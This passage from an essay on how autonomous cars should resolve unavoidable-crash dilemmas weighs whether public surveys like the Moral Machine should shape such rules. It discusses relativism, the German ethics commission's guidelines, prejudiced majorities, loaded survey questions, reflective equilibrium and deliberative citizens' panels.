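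The rules are more informative if "belief" means a considered judgment. The commission spent about nine months on its guidelines, while a Moral Machine visitor answered 13 dilemmas in one sitting. If a bishop, a car executive and a consumer advocate can all accept a rule after months of debate, other Germans might accept it too. But people with less legal training might find the constitutional arguments less persuasive, so the rule is worth testing on a representative sample.

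The law binds manufacturers whatever surveys find. Pölzler assumes that cars will obey local law, so a car programmed according to moral relativism would have to ignore age in Germany, even if a perfect survey found that 90% of Germans wanted it to save the child. On his simple definition of relativism, the law would then require the car to act wrongly.

### Should public opinion count at all?

The philosopher John Harris thinks surveys like the Moral Machine have no moral value. In their chapter *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair set out his 2020 attack on the project and reply to it.

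Harris argues that a society's public morality develops over a long time, through its history, art, literature and personal experience. He denies that the instant, uninformed preferences collected by the Moral Machine, given "as if playing a computer game", are public morality at all. The website's data partly support him, because users favoured executives in their clicks but not in their slider settings, although they favoured the young in both. His objection is a good reason to distrust quick answers and to give people more time and information, but it doesn't show that considered answers would be worthless.

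He also argues that a majority can be wrong, and compares polling people about ethics to finding out whether the world is flat by asking which answer they would prefer. A relativist would reject the comparison because she thinks moral truth, unlike the shape of the Earth, depends on what people believe. A universalist has to take it more seriously. The chapter responds that majorities aren't especially likely to be wrong, and that some political philosophers, such as David Miller, test theories of justice partly against everyday beliefs.

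The chapter also gives a reason to doubt that experts do better. It quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who by 2015 had found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of wording and order on moral judgments. This weakens the case for trusting a philosopher's intuition about the boy and the adult over a bus driver's. It matters less for the German commission, because the commission published its reasons and anyone can check them without trusting the members' intuitions.

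Harris's remaining objection is legal. In an English case from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate an unconscious cabin boy to save themselves and a third man, and the court ruled that necessity was no defence to murder. Harris concludes that researchers can't assume that a car may kill an innocent person to save others. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that democracies can change their laws, and that public preferences are a normal reason for doing so. A preference isn't immoral just because it conflicts with a law, since the law may be wrong. They accept that new laws must respect constitutional rights, which may be the most important limit in Germany.

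They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, while a government regulates cars in advance. The commission drew the same distinction in its rule 8 but was more cautious. A court can excuse a driver after looking at everything that happened, but the commission doubted that anyone could program such judgments beforehand.

A more general worry is that surveys record what people think, which alone doesn't show what a car ought to do. Hölzer calls this the risk of an is-ought fallacy. The inference needs another premise. A relativist would add that an action is right if the majority believes it is, and a democrat could add that people should have a say in rules that put their lives at risk. Either premise makes the inference valid, but a survey can't establish either one.

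Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists. But the chapter quotes his regret that German citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed", as they did on whether to save the larger group.

### Prejudiced majorities

The best-known objection to relativism applies to cars. Pölzler imagines a society where most people believe a car should always save white people over people of colour. Under the simple definition, cars in that society ought to do so. A statistical model trained on that society's answers would learn the same preference, and an engineer who judged the model only by its accuracy would have no reason to remove that preference.

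Pölzler's preferred reply comes from the philosopher David Wong, who holds that societies can have different moral truths only within limits set by human nature and the human condition. One society might then be right to save the boy and another to save the adult, but none could be right to favour white people or men. Engineers would still need to know where those limits are. Pölzler doesn't say whether they allow a preference for the young, which the German commission firmly rejected.

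Rule 9 forbids favouring either gender, which conflicts with the finding that respondents in every cluster of countries favoured women over men on average. Pölzler takes some comfort from this finding, since it suggests that few societies would want cars that favour men, but cars that favour women would also discriminate by gender.

Banning such preferences doesn't guarantee equal protection either. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, explains that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, so a car may notice a child later than an adult. Training data can also contain too few examples of some groups. To correct this, developers have to label children as children in the data and check how well the car detects them, so they may need to consider age during development even if the car ignores it in a crash.

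### Loaded questions

Surveys are also open to abuse by the people who run them. Di Fabio has publicly worried that China could program cars to spare people with high scores in its social-credit system, which rewards behaviour the state approves of. Pölzler adds that rich people might bribe officials or manufacturers to protect their own families. Both kinds of abuse are possible without surveys, but frequent survey-based updates would make them easier to hide.

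A government could get the majority it wanted by choosing which answers to offer, without falsifying any data. One that wanted cars to favour the young could use Bigman and Gray's two-answer question, and one that wanted cars to ignore age could add their option of equal treatment. Both could publish their questions and answers in full and say truthfully that they had followed the majority.

A reasonable precaution would be to choose several formats before the survey starts and have an independent body run it. The government would find it hard to cheat if every format produced the same majority. If the formats disagreed, as they do on age, the car's setting shouldn't be based on any one of them. The commission similarly recommended that an independent body review its guidelines in public.

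### Filtering preferences through moral theories

In 2021 the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a way to use public preferences without simply obeying them, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. They built on John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, and applied it to public policy.

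As Hölzer describes the method, researchers collect public preferences and "launder" them, removing answers that reflect bias or a badly designed question. They also choose the moral theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. A policy has more support the better it matches both the filtered preferences and the theories. In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair added human rights as a tie-breaker for unclear results.

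The table applies the method to two questions, using Bigman and Gray's second study for the public's view.

| | Should the car favour the young? | Should it save the larger group? |
|---|---|---|
| Public preferences after filtering | 39% yes, 61% would ignore age | 82% yes, 18% would ignore numbers |
| Kantian ethics | No, because it forbids distinctions by personal features | No, if it means offsetting lives |
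| Utilitarianism | Yes, because younger people have more life ahead on average | Yes |
| Human rights | No, because most jurisdictions ban age discrimination | Neither required nor forbidden, on Kirchmair's reading |

The theories conflict on age and the public is divided, so Paulo and Kirchmair rely on human rights and conclude that the car should ignore age. The theories also conflict on numbers, but the public's preference is strong enough to support saving the larger group. Their method therefore matches German law on age but goes further than the law on numbers.

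The result on age depends heavily on the filter. If researchers include the two-answer question, 96% favour the young. Support for saving the larger group is weaker than that, so there would be no tie to settle by appealing to human rights. The filter is justified, given what that question leaves out, but it gives whoever decides which studies count more influence on the outcome than the respondents have.

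Hölzer criticises the method for not specifying how much the preferences and the theories should each count. He also questions whether human rights are an independent consideration. Kantian ethics already opposes distinctions by age, and a human right against discrimination may rest on much the same reasons, so using human rights as a tie-breaker could count one argument twice. The tie-breaker can also rule out an option without determining what to do instead, since a car that ignores age still needs a rule for whom to hit.

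A strict relativist couldn't use the method as it stands, because it gives weight to moral theories that most people in a society may reject. But she could explain the theories to people in that society and then ask what they think.

### Letting people deliberate first

According to Kirchmair, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission declined in September 2020 to prescribe an answer to every dilemma and called for the public to take part in finding answers.

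A citizens' panel could do this while addressing Harris's complaint about thoughtless clicking. Organisers would recruit a representative sample, explain what the cars can and can't detect, and let lawyers, engineers and supporters of rival moral theories argue their case. Participants would discuss the crash in small groups and then answer privately, so nobody had to defend an unpopular view in public.

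The organisers would also need a comparison group that answered the same questions twice without any discussion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that some people change their answers within a week anyway, and without a comparison group the organisers could mistake those changes for the effect of the debate. With 150 people in each group, the difference between the groups' final answers would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 770 people in each group. Both estimates are too low, because people who talk to each other influence each other's answers.

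Even with a large panel, the relativist would still have to decide whether a car should follow people's present beliefs or the beliefs they would reach after reflection. Suppose 60% of the country believes that a car should save the child, but by the end of the discussion 60% of the panel wants it to ignore age. Everybody who wasn't on the panel still believes what they believed before, so the car should save the child if it follows present beliefs, but ignore age if it follows the beliefs people would reach after reflection.
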